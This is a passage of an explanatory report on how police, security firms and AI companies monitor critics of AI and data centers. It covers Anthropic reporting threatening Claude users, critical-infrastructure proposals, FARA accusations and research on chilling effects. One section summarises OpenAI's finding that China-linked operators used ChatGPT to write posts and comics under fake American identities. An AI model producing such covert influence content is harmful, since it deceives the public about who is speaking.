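Other firms sell similar work, mostly to companies. Boguslaw (2026), who reported WIRED's article, described several of them in August in The American Prospect, a progressive magazine. He obtained a March 2025 email in which RANE Network, a corporate intelligence company, offered the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission a report on "anti-technology sector sentiment". The report would cover conspiracy theories, supply chains and what technology companies could do to protect themselves.

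In a May 2026 webinar, RANE's analysts listed the people protesting against AI, including artists worried about copyright, labor unions and laid-off employees. They warned that some anti-tech and environmental groups had a history of moving from protest to violent extremism. RANE owns Stratfor, an intelligence firm it bought in 2020. Emails that hackers took from Stratfor in 2011 showed that it had monitored critics of Dow Chemical and Coca-Cola.

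Kroll, a much larger investigations firm, advertised "risk intelligence" to data center operators in June, with activism and labor tensions among the subjects. On 31 July, Liferaft, owned by the security company Securitas, published an analysis of thousands of posts about AI executives and data centers. Its analysts warned of a shift "from personal frustration to coordinated rhetoric", a phrase that could describe people planning an attack but also describes neighbors agreeing on what to say at a zoning hearing.

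The passages Boguslaw quotes from these products describe moods and movements and name no private critic, though he calls the products dossiers about critics, which suggests files on named people. RANE's email was only a sales pitch, and he does not report that the commission bought anything. The firms are clearly selling a view of public opposition as a security problem, but it's less clear how much they know about any individual.

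### Anthropic's security team

Public statements by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, give a partial view of how an AI company does this work. *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026), published in The Prospect on 9 September, drew on a job posting, a podcast and earlier news reports. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

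The August job posting was for an intelligence specialist, paid $180,000 to $230,000 a year, to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" global threats. It lists activism among those threats, along with terrorism, crime and foreign governments that target AI companies, and doesn't limit it to activism that involves threats or violence. A security team does need to know when a large protest is planned outside its offices, but it can prepare for the crowd without investigating the protesters.

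Two Anthropic security managers appeared on the 2025 podcast with James Neufeld, the head of Samdesk, a firm that Anthropic pays to detect risks. One manager, Keon Ellison, recalled an executive's trip to a large city the year before. Samdesk gave the team about an hour's warning that organizers had moved a protest to an earlier time. The team chose another route and took the executive in through a hotel's service entrance, according to Boguslaw. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, the technology journalist Brian Merchant mocked a company that needs real-time surveillance to help its executives "avoid contact with the public".

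This is weak evidence that Anthropic tracks critics of AI. In the quoted passages, Ellison does not say what the protest was about, and it may have had nothing to do with AI. His team needed the protest's time and place, and he doesn't mention collecting names.

Boguslaw also quotes a manager who hoped to move toward "predictive and preventative threat engagement", which Boguslaw calls a "pre-crime" approach. The manager was describing a goal on a podcast with the head of a supplier, and everyone there had a reason to make the technology sound impressive.

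The practice that matters most for activists is Anthropic's tracking of individuals. In July the company told The Wall Street Journal, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and said this helped it catch escalation early. The newspaper reported that Anthropic's security team had already been tracking several people involved in incidents that the company reported to police.

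There is a good case for such a process, because a security team that kept no records of individuals could not have done much with Stop AI's warning about Sam Kirchner.

But the July statement, as Boguslaw quotes it, does not define "concerning". Most people would accept a list of those who had made threats or repeatedly tried to get into the building, but far fewer would accept one that included anyone who had come to three protests. Guards can protect employees without knowing who the protesters are, and a team can plan around a march if it knows the route. A company that keeps names should be able to explain what each person did to get on the list, especially if it might pass the name to police.

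### The Claude user in San Francisco

Anthropic's best-known report to police concerned a man who had threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a chat with Claude. Later accounts disagree about the timing. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, published the story on 4 September 2026, using a police report it had obtained. Common Dreams wrote that Anthropic had called the police "last year", while Boguslaw, writing on 9 September, dated the Standard's article to August.

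Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI* (2026) reports that the police report dates the chat to 14 August 2026 and says Anthropic contacted the police four days later. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) adds, from the Standard's account, that the man wrote on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic called at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The weekdays confirm the year, because 14 August was a Friday in 2026 and a Thursday in 2025.

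The man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic banned his account and told the police that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". He told the Standard he had been joking. By 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him.

Anthropic was right to take this seriously. Brinsa writes that days after the chat, security guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said an executive would be killed. But the delay is troubling. If Anthropic believed a man with a rifle was about to kill its staff, it is hard to see why it waited until Tuesday, unless nobody read the chat over the weekend.

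The other is that Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing its own policy. A company can have good privacy reasons to require a court order, but here officers learned of a user's alleged plan to commit mass murder without seeing what he had written. They had to rely on a summary written by the company that was also the target, and it was more sweeping than the words since reported. The full chat might have made him look more dangerous or less so.

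Anthropic shared more in a later case. On 24 November a South Korean man threatened to blow up its headquarters, and the company sent his messages and user information to the FBI, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026). Korean police searched his apartment on 2 December, found no explosives and decided he posed no danger. He said he had been swearing at the chatbot because he disliked its answers.

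The other known cases have even less to do with activism. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes a woman facing a felony charge over messages in which she allegedly threatened the sheriff's office. She said she used Claude as a diary. In San Antonio, police arrested a man over questions about shooting at an elementary school that he had typed into a chat. None of these accounts identifies the user as an activist. They show that Anthropic reports people for threats made to its chatbot, but there is no known case of it giving police someone's name for protesting against AI.

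### The pressure to report

Companies may report more people in future, because failing to report a killer can be very expensive. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Standard that AI companies "face significant liability" if they stay silent and a crime follows. He also warned that as the companies become more hated, they come under more pressure to "over-disclose", even though they know police shouldn't be targeting some of the people they name.

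British Columbia has sued OpenAI for not warning the police about a ChatGPT user who later committed a mass shooting in the province. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the user's descriptions of gun violence, Mother Jones (2026) reports. Staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided there was no "credible and imminent" risk and only banned the account. The user, who was 18, carried out the shooting eight months later.

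After a case like that, an employee who is unsure about a chat will be tempted to report it. A mistaken report may bring officers to an innocent person's door, but it is unlikely to harm the company nearly as much as failing to report someone who goes on to kill. Goldman's point applies especially to people who are angry at AI companies, because there are more of them every year and some will express their anger crudely.

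The companies' published rules give them wide discretion to disclose what users write. OpenAI has said it may tell police about an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to Futurism. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property". The reference to property matters to activists because a message about wrecking equipment at an empty construction site might qualify for disclosure under Anthropic's policy but not under OpenAI's.

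Brinsa's main complaint is that Anthropic's policies cover what the company may do, but not who decides or how serious a threat has to be. Outsiders also can't count these decisions. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic's report on government requests lists no emergency requests from police in the second half of 2025, but the report leaves out cases Anthropic refers on its own initiative.

Protesters have a practical reason to be careful, because anyone who uses Claude to plan a demonstration against Anthropic is typing the plan into Anthropic's own system. In the Florida case, according to the arrest report, automated monitoring flagged the threatening messages and employees then read them. There is no evidence that Anthropic searches chats for plans to protest lawfully, but a joke about burning the place down might well lead someone to read the rest of the conversation.

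### Should AI be critical infrastructure?

Companies and the government could soon share information about threats to AI more routinely. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, asked the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure. US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, members of the 16 existing sectors get priority for federal help, including incident response and real-time threat intelligence, often for free.

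The proposal is in ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov. Their AI sector includes the companies that develop models as well as data centers and chipmakers. They want information to move in both directions:

- AI companies would report cyber incidents to the government under a 2022 law.
- Intelligence agencies would write estimates of the risks to the sector and share them with companies, "as permitted by law and regulation".
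- A federal task force would audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of data centers and help to write enforceable standards.

Kelly and Maksimov argue that a few companies build the models everyone else relies on, so one corrupted model could damage software in many industries. They also think no company can hold off a foreign government alone. They worry about spies stealing model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and attackers secretly tampering with training data. To show that the danger is real, they cite Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

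Kelly and Maksimov do not include protesters, residents or critics of AI among the threats they describe. The closest passage is about electrical substations, which are often lightly guarded and which one armed person can in some cases damage. They have a foreign adversary in mind, but a police office told to protect a substation would also look for suspects nearby, and might start with people who had campaigned against the data center it serves.

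### The Prospect's objection

In September, Boguslaw argued that the proposed designation would give AI companies more access to intelligence from federal law enforcement and let them influence how agencies see threats to their profits. In November, Boguslaw (2026) wrote in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that industry groups wanted companies and federal agencies to exchange more information on American citizens. He also wrote that, according to unnamed sources, the designation would "serve largely to step up surveillance" of individual critics.

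ARI's report doesn't support the November claim. Kelly and Maksimov ask for estimates of risks to an entire sector, not files on people, and the incidents companies would have to report are cyberattacks. Boguslaw's sources may know of private lobbying that goes beyond the report, but readers can't judge that without knowing who the sources are or what they saw. Boguslaw was also a little unfair to ARI in September, when he quoted it as calling AI "so vital to the United States". Those words come from the 2001 statute that defines critical infrastructure, although ARI does argue that AI meets the definition.

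The September argument is much harder to answer. The Philadelphia analysts listed complaints about utility bills when writing about threats to infrastructure. If federal analysts took the same approach, companies could learn from an estimate for the AI sector which local groups were becoming more vocal, and nothing in ARI's recommendations would specifically keep lawful protest out of it. Fusion centers already regard companies as part of their audience. In a statement printed in *Cops Are Spying on People Who Criticize AI Data Centers Online*, Sergeant Eric Gripp of the Philadelphia police included businesses among those the centers serve.

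However, ARI is unlikely to support domestic spying. Common Dreams' *Americans Agree*, an opinion piece from March, cites an ARI poll in which 76% of Americans opposed letting the government force AI companies to give it unrestricted access to their technology for surveilling citizens. Maksimov told CyberScoop that she wanted an agency able to coordinate across the whole government, and described the infrastructure behind American AI as "very vulnerable" to physical and cyber attacks. Neither the poll nor her explanation would bind the officials who ran the new system, but both suggest that ARI could accept an explicit, one-sentence ban on sharing information about peaceful critics.

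Blocking the proposal would not stop the monitoring, since police wrote all of the 2026 documents without any such designation for AI. Some companies may get the designation anyway, because a program DHS started in July lets the head of its infrastructure agency add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, who once ran that agency's risk center, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be covered eventually. Matt Hayden, another former homeland security official, predicts a bureaucratic fight over which department would be in charge.

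### Why people who want safer AI disagree

People who fear dangerous AI have good reason to support much of what ARI proposes. Anyone who steals the weights of a powerful model can run it without the developer's safeguards. Enforceable standards would also bind companies that now largely decide for themselves how well to protect their models.

But the proposal would also help the industry grow. The agency in charge could arrange financing and speed up construction, including through "streamlined permitting", while data center opponents are fighting for slower permits and proper hearings. Officials who have formally declared the industry too vital to disrupt may also find it harder to consider the halt that PauseAI wants. An AI risk advocate could therefore fully agree with Kelly and Maksimov about stolen weights and still oppose the designation.

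People who fear AI disagree about Anthropic. Early in 2026 it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance, a decision many critics of the 2026 documents would applaud. Its leaders warn about the dangers of AI, as did the hundreds of people who marched to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July. The marchers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has given the protesters a slogan. Some people with these fears work at Anthropic because they think a careful company should be at the front of the field, while others protest outside because they think no company should be building such systems.

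It is reasonable for employees to want a security team that recognizes a dangerous person before he reaches the lobby, and for protesters to want to know whether that team has their names. In August, Amodei blamed the public's dislike of AI on "a crisis of trust", writing that people suspect companies of finding new ways "to screw them over". Anthropic could reduce that suspicion, at little risk to its staff, by publishing its criteria for treating someone as a person of interest and the number of users it reports to the police each year.

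## Why are AI critics now accused of serving a foreign power?

The 2026 documents came from analysts who were looking for people who might turn violent. That summer, Republican politicians began asking whether China was behind the critics of AI. The suspicion is understandable because the United States and China are competing over AI, and anyone who delays an American data center arguably helps China, even if they only wanted to protect their well. But the accusers have often gone further and claimed, on thin evidence, that critics are working for China.

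### From a hunch to a federal warning

Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, suggested at an industry meeting on 4 March 2026 that China and Russia might be feeding American journalists misinformation about data centers. He wasn't sure it was happening, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Suggests China May Be Behind Negative Data Center Sentiment in U.S.* (2026).

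Three months later, on 4 June, Guthrie sounded much surer. He and two subcommittee chairmen wrote of "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" against American AI. They addressed the letter to FBI Director Kash Patel and to David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, co-chairs of the president's science and technology council, and asked for a briefing by 18 June, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. One of their sources was a report by the advocacy group Power The Future. The group's summary, *House Republicans Launch Probe After PTF Exposes Foreign Anti-Data Center Campaigns*, focuses on national environmental organizations. *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that the Republicans claimed "strong evidence" that campaigns linked to China were at least partly behind the growing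 local opposition. TechNet, a technology industry association, called the evidence compelling.

Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche on 10 June about what he described as a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party, that is trying to manipulate American opinion on data centers (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). Cotton accepted that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources. He complained that nobody in the network had been charged under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people acting for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department, and he asked for a full investigation. Six House Republicans sent Blanche a similar request on 21 July (Office of Representative Gooden, 2026).

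President Trump went much further in September. On the 14th he posted, "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers." He said that only China was happy about it and warned "Traitors" to beware. In another post he described people who say that AI will destroy the world and that data centers are bad for a neighborhood as "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". Trump treated AI risk advocates and data center opponents as one hostile movement, which none of the published police passages does.

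The Justice Department issued its notice on 16 September, reminding citizens and noncitizens that anyone who acts in public "as an agent of any foreign power" must register or notify the government. It gave the example of "public demonstrations designed to further the propaganda or other goals of the foreign power" and mentioned a maximum of five years in prison. Raw Story's *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison for aiding 'foreign power'* (2026) quotes the passage and points out that the department named nobody and did not mention AI or data centers. The department also promised not to inhibit protected speech or let people's political beliefs "illegitimately" influence its decisions, according to The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents*.

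Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, concluded from the timing that AI protesters were the real target of the notice. He may be right, since it came two days after Trump's first posts. But he also wrote that anyone who publicly furthers a foreign power's goals must notify the government, when the requirement applies only to that power's agents. He gives two dates, 10 and 19 September, for a post in which Trump said he would look for "BAD" through the existing criminal and civil justice system. The 19th must be correct, because the post's serial number is higher than those of the posts from the 14th. This means Trump made that threat three days after the notice.

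The department may have had other reasons for its warning. In August, a month before Trump's posts, it had signaled that it might soon finish long-delayed changes to the FARA rules (Mondaq, *FARA's Future*). No official is known to have connected the warning with AI. Lawyers still noticed its reference to demonstrations, and *DOJ's Unusual Warning Puts Protests In FARA Crosshairs* (Izant and Turgeon, 2026) treated it as a new risk for protesters.

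### Neville Roy Singham's network

Cotton's main example is Neville Roy Singham, an American technology businessman who lives in Shanghai and funds a network of left-wing nonprofits in the United States. Cotton wrote that the network had produced content against American AI infrastructure for years and that "various investigations" had found that the Chinese government was its "ultimate paymaster".

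The public evidence is strongest on Singham's closeness to Chinese state media. The Washington Times (2026) cites a 2023 New York Times investigation, which found that he "works closely with the Chinese government media machine". Singham says he does not work at the party's direction. Even if the investigation was right, his media work doesn't show that Beijing supplies the money. Singham is wealthy enough to pay for activism himself, and Cotton's letter lists no transaction that would settle the question.

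The most detailed claims about data centers come from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes bitcoin. Sam Lyman, its head of research and a former Treasury adviser, published one report in May and another on 29 June. The second concerns the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which Lyman calls the political arm of Singham's network. *Anchetă federală „enormă" împotriva miliardarului marxist Singham* (Vlădescu, 2026), a Romanian news article, summarizes the report as finding that the party took part in 21 campaigns in 14 states, which led to ten local moratoriums, one permanent ban and four rejected or withdrawn projects. Lyman says the campaigns delayed, reduced or blocked about $23.6 billion in proposed investment.

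These figures show that an organized socialist party joined a number of local fights, some of which the opponents won. Lyman credits the party with a critical role, but the figures don't show how many fights would have ended differently without it, since a single campaign can include socialists, farmers and a homeowners' association. He also accepts that many residents have legitimate concerns about water, electricity and land.

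Cotton added that foreign-funded charities tied to the campaign had "reportedly" sent more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, with a significant portion going to groups leading the fight against data centers. He did not say how large that portion was or what the groups spent it on. A grant to a national environmental group for work on rivers would count toward the total, even if a local branch later used its own money to oppose a data center.

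His last example matters more to AI risk advocates. Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted a panel on "the existential threat of AI", and Cotton called two of the four speakers "Chinese government affiliates". One was a professor at Tsinghua University, which Cotton linked to military research. Cotton does not claim in the letter that Beijing told the speakers what to say or that Sanders took instructions. People who want an international treaty on AI have to talk to Chinese scientists, because a treaty without China would be close to useless. If sharing a stage with them is suspicious, PauseAI could hardly pursue such a treaty, its main goal, without attracting suspicion.

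### What Chinese accounts posted about data centers

Better evidence of Chinese interference appeared on the day Cotton sent his letter, when OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the operators of one group, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon", probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans, and asked for comments and comic strips about data centers raising household electricity costs. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the results.

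OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also reported that the campaigns did not seem effective. The second group mostly attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI linked it to accounts that had spread false stories about stolen ChatGPT data, and most of those posts attracted little or no engagement.

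OpenAI needs data centers and has reason to want their opponents discredited, so its finding that the campaign persuaded almost nobody is quite credible. But operators could do the same work with a Chinese model running on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see it, and OpenAI says Chinese planning documents favor such models. Other campaigns may exist that nobody has caught. Lyman's first report also describes Chinese and Russian state media criticizing the American build-out while their governments invest in AI at home. Readers can see who publishes that propaganda.

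The Chinese accounts copied a complaint from Americans who were already angry about their electricity bills. The people running them took a real story from a regional American newspaper about the prices a power grid operator pays for capacity and turned it into cartoons. The Philadelphia analysts had already listed such complaints as warning signs, so a resident's complaint about a bill now resembles both a police warning sign and a Chinese talking point.

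### How much of the opposition could China explain?

The evidence so far suggests that the party has been involved in very little of the opposition to data centers. Lyman's 21 campaigns compare with the 833 opposition groups that Data Center Watch counted in the spring. Campaigns and groups are different units, but if each campaign stood for one group, the party would have been involved with about 2.5% of the groups. Elena Schlossberg's campaign in Virginia dates from 2014, before most of the present AI industry existed.

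The accusation also fits poorly with the opposition's politics. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed a local data center, including 63% of Republicans, according to Raw Story. Republicans lead 55% of the opposition, according to the headline of TechRadar's *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-data center sentiment*. A Marxist network might help fill a hall in Denver or Madison, but it is unlikely to explain why conservative farmers in Oklahoma oppose data centers.

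A better version of the accusation would be that foreign money or messaging made a difference in a few places where the outcome was close. That could be true, and voters there would be entitled to know. Showing it would require records of who paid for a campaign and who made its decisions, which would also matter in a FARA case.

### What makes someone a foreign agent?

Congress passed FARA in 1938 to combat Nazi propaganda. The law requires people who carry out foreign influence to disclose what they are doing, but doesn't ban it. Somebody normally has to register only if they act as the agent of a foreign principal and do work the law covers, such as trying to influence American policy or public opinion. Even then, an exemption may apply.

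The definition of a foreign principal covers foreign companies, organizations and private individuals as well as governments. It can even include an American citizen domiciled abroad, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press pointed out in comments to the Justice Department (RCFP, 2025). A prosecutor who thought Singham had settled permanently in Shanghai could therefore treat him as the foreign principal without tracing any money to the Chinese government.

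Agency is the harder part to prove. An agent is someone who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal. The law also covers people who take instructions from an intermediary that a foreign principal mostly controls or funds. The Nation's *The DOJ Is Using "Foreign Agents" Accusations to Repress Black Liberation Organizers* paraphrases this clause in a way that suggests partial foreign funding could be enough alone. But the statute's funding test applies to the intermediary, and the accused person must still have acted at someone's order, request or direction.

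Suppose a retired nurse in Ohio sees a cartoon on X about families paying for the electricity that data centers use. A contractor for a Chinese provincial government posted it from a fake American account. She shares it and later makes the same point to the county board. She has spread Chinese propaganda, and Beijing may be pleased. But she is not an agent under FARA, because nobody asked her to do this and she acts only for herself. That would be true even if she knew where the cartoon came from and agreed with it.

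If a nonprofit in the same county accepted $100,000 from an American businessman who lives permanently in Shanghai, and he chose which data center it fought, set the rally dates and approved the leaflets, it would be doing political work in the United States at a foreign principal's direction. It would probably have to register unless an exemption applied, even if everything in the leaflets was accurate and no Chinese official had ever heard of the project.

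If the businessman had given the same sum for general expenses and left every decision to the nonprofit's board, the case for agency would be much weaker. Cases in between are harder to judge. A funder might write that a rally in May "would be wonderful", and a group hoping to have its grant renewed might take that as an instruction. A determined prosecutor would first argue that the remark was a "request", the loosest term in the definition.

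A group that registers can go on protesting. It has to file a detailed statement within ten days of becoming an agent, update it every six months, and send the government copies of its leaflets and other materials within 48 hours of distributing them, according to Mondaq's *Southern District Of Florida Sees Rare FARA Conviction*. For most local groups, the label "foreign agent" would do more damage than the paperwork. The five-year sentence is for willful violations, so an honest mistake shouldn't lead to prison. But the department can also ask a court to order a group to register.

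The notice also cited Section 951, a law that makes it a crime to act for a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general. It covers only agents of governments and their officials, and prosecutors usually reserve it for conduct that resembles spying, as the law firm Wiley explains in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*. It can also apply to propaganda, as in the case of a former California mayor named Wang. Her website posed as a news source for local Chinese Americans and did not disclose where its Chinese government content came from, Mondaq reports. Prosecutors treated her, unlike the nurse, as acting for Beijing.

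### Foreign members, grants and sister organizations

Having foreign members does not make a group a foreign agent. An Indian engineer who joins a protest in San Francisco brings her own opinions, and her presence does not give the group any duty to India.

Foreign sister organizations are a bigger legal problem, and they may well be in friendly countries. PauseAI began in the Netherlands, and a campaign for a global treaty naturally holds protests in several countries at once. A Dutch nonprofit counts as a foreign principal just as a Chinese company does. If it asked American volunteers to hold a rally outside OpenAI on a certain day, a literal reading of FARA might require them to register. Having its own leaders should help PauseAI US, but a small chapter that takes its plans from abroad would have a weaker defense. Covington's *FARA* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that a literal reading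 could cover nonprofit advocacy groups, think tanks and universities.

The Justice Department has not always read the law that way. *FARA Advisory Opinions Impacting Nonprofits*, by the ICNL, a legal center for nonprofits, describes an American nonprofit that worked with a foreign entity, represented it before US officials and distributed materials in a way that FARA covers. The department still exempted the nonprofit, because the work directly advanced the group's own aims and dealt with harms in the United States, and no foreign government or party was directing it. An American group that wants to stop a data center in its own county, with advice from friends in Europe, could make a similar argument.

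It can't be sure the argument will keep working. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration proposed judging that exemption by the "totality of the circumstances". RCFP objected that such a vague test could lead to "selective and politicized" enforcement. In August 2026 the department was considering a final rule that would adopt many, but not all, of the proposals. Congress could go further. The FRONT Act, a 2025 bill, would make certain tax-exempt groups register if they receive money from a "foreign country of concern", according to Wiley's *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*. Under the bill as described, the nonprofit with the hands-off donor might lose its best defense, that nobody told it what to do.

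Groups with money or partners abroad can protect themselves fairly easily. They can put in writing that a grant leaves decisions to the recipient, keep minutes that show who chose a campaign, and turn down donors who want to approve leaflets. They can also ask the Justice Department for an advisory opinion, although a group that distrusts the department may not want to disclose its finances to it. Anyone can report a group to the department's FARA unit, which keeps its investigations confidential, according to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A developer could therefore report neighbors who are delaying its project without the neighbors necessarily finding out.

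### Investigations and replies

Two known investigations concern Singham's network. Fox News reported on 29 June that the Justice Department had opened a grand jury investigation. According to Vlădescu's article, Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, is handling it. A grand jury hears evidence and decides whether to bring charges, so the investigation shows that prosecutors are interested but not that anybody broke the law. It concerns the finances of the network, which campaigns on many subjects, so data centers may be a small part of the investigation.

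The House Ways and Means Committee is investigating whether the network uses tax-exempt money to advance Chinese Communist Party interests. By late October it had named 21 people, including Singham, whom it might question under oath. Two nonprofits linked to him, The People's Forum and BreakThrough News, refused its demand for financial records, according to The Tribune's *Neville Roy Singham linked non-profits reject US Congress diktat*. BreakThrough News called the threat to question its journalists "coercive retaliation" that would chill independent reporting. That objection has force against questions about editorial decisions, but less against a request to see who funds a tax-exempt organization.

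Civil liberties groups had criticized FARA well before the September notice. The ICNL (2025) accepts that the government has a clear interest in regulating foreign governments' intervention in American politics, but argues that the law burdens ordinary cross-border work and infringes on protected speech. Responding to the notice itself, Klippenstein described its targets as "normal people" caught up in a national security mirage. PauseAI and Stop AI are not known to have replied to the notice.

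Prosecutors brought only seven criminal cases under FARA between 1966 and 2015, though they have brought more since. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told them to limit criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, and she disbanded the FBI task force that investigated covert foreign influence. Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement In 2025* describes how NSPM-7 then directed FARA enforcement at nonprofits and at Americans with foreign ties. As of early December 2026, no charges were publicly known against Singham, his network or any other critic of AI for acting as a foreign agent in the fight over data centers.

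## What does research say about whether surveillance silences people?

Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil rights lawyer, expected police to look harder at ordinary complaints about data centers. He told The Intercept, "I hope that would not chill the appropriate dialogue" about how the buildings affect communities. Daniel Horowitz wrote in The Blaze that it was disgraceful to watch police "silence Americans on behalf of Big Tech". But his examples were people officers had removed from meetings, and he named nobody who had stayed home for fear of being watched.

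Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or protest because they fear being watched or punished. In June 2026, a chilling effect on AI's critics was still a prediction, because the public had known about the documents for only a few days. Researchers have tested the general idea for more than a decade, and most have found some effect, usually a small one.

### From a news story to a closed mouth

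Suppose a retired teacher near Philadelphia reads that police analysts count complaints about utility bills as a sign of rising danger. She first has to believe it. Then she has to decide whether it could apply to her, which may depend on whether she has ever posted about her bill. Next she weighs the risks of speaking against what it might achieve. She may also guess at what her neighbors will do, because attending a hearing with 12 people would achieve less and expose her more than attending one with 200. Finally, she might stay silent, choose milder words, move the conversation to a private chat, or carry on as before.

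Whether surveillance silences an activist depends more on whether she believes she is being watched than on whether she is. A secret bulletin can change how an officer treats her, but it can't frighten her if she doesn't know about it. Reporters gave activists grounds for that belief by publishing the documents, though that's hardly a reason to have kept the documents secret.

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how people weigh the costs of dissent. Each person has an amount of dissent she would like to express, from 0 to 1, and a degree of boldness, which measures how much she minds holding back. An authority punishes any dissent it notices above a certain level. Stronger dissent is easier to notice, and more surveillance makes the authority more likely to notice milder dissent too.

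Suppose a woman wants to dissent at a level of 0.8 and has a boldness of 1, under an authority that tolerates dissent up to 0.2 and punishes every offender equally. Toning her dissent down to 0.2 keeps her safe and is worth 0.4 to her. Speaking her mind is worth 1 minus the expected punishment. Without added surveillance, the authority notices her 80% of the time, so with a punishment of 0.7, speaking out is worth 1 − 0.56 = 0.44, and she does it. Under complete surveillance, it is worth only 0.30, and she holds back. With a punishment of 0.5, speaking out is still worth 0.50 under complete surveillance, so she speaks out with or without the added surveillance.

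In this model, surveillance silences people only through the punishment they expect, so without punishment everyone says what they like. The closest real evidence fits this reasonably well. Daymude and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which personal legal threats, and certainty that the government was watching, led to more self-censorship than a law that only stated what was forbidden. For the retired teacher, the possible punishments are vague, such as a visit from an officer, an awkward question from an employer, or the word "extremist" beside her name. Schneier on Security's *Chilling Effects of Trump's War on Free Speech* lists uncertainty among the main causes of chilling, along with surveillance, personal threats and abuse of power. Vagueness would then add to the chilling effect, because she can't rule out the worst case.

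### What people stopped reading after Snowden

The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing classified documents from Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor. The documents described PRISM, a program for collecting data from large internet companies. Because millions of people learned at about the same time that the government might be able to see what they did online, researchers could compare people's behavior before and after the news.

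In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs, suicide attacks and eco-terrorism, from January 2012 to August 2014. He took the subjects from a list of keywords that DHS used to monitor social media. DHS said the list helped analysts with "situational awareness", the same phrase the Philadelphia police used in 2026 to defend their center's reports. Penney also asked 415 internet users to rate the topics. They were only moderately inclined (2.62 on a scale of 1 to 5) to avoid the topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online.

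Visits to the articles dropped by about 30% as soon as the news broke. The drop was just under 25% when Penney left out the article on Hamas, which had drawn huge numbers of readers in two of the months because of fighting in Gaza. Visits had been growing by about 41,000 a month, but after June 2013 they shrank by about 26,000 a month.

The true effect was probably smaller than the headline figure. English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its visits that June, so fear of surveillance could explain only around ten percentage points of the drop. Penney compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles on security agencies, which few people would worry about reading. In one version of the analysis, traffic fell by 26% for the sensitive articles and 19% for the others, although the 19% drop was not statistically significant. After he corrected for the similarity between one month's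 traffic and the next, the figures were 25% and 7%. The gap is convincing, but its size depends a good deal on the method.

Penney had no true control group, because everyone had heard the same news. His data also measure page loads, not readers. In a later book chapter, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, he writes of "tens of millions of people, maybe more", which is more than page counts can establish. His series stops in August 2014, so it can't show whether readers eventually came back.

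*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) also found a drop in some Google searches. It followed 282 search terms in 11 countries through 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how likely a term was to get someone into trouble. Searches for the terms that seemed riskiest with the US government fell by roughly 10% compared with the rest. In the United States, the drop was mainly in those terms. People in the other countries also searched less for things that might embarrass them in front of a friend.

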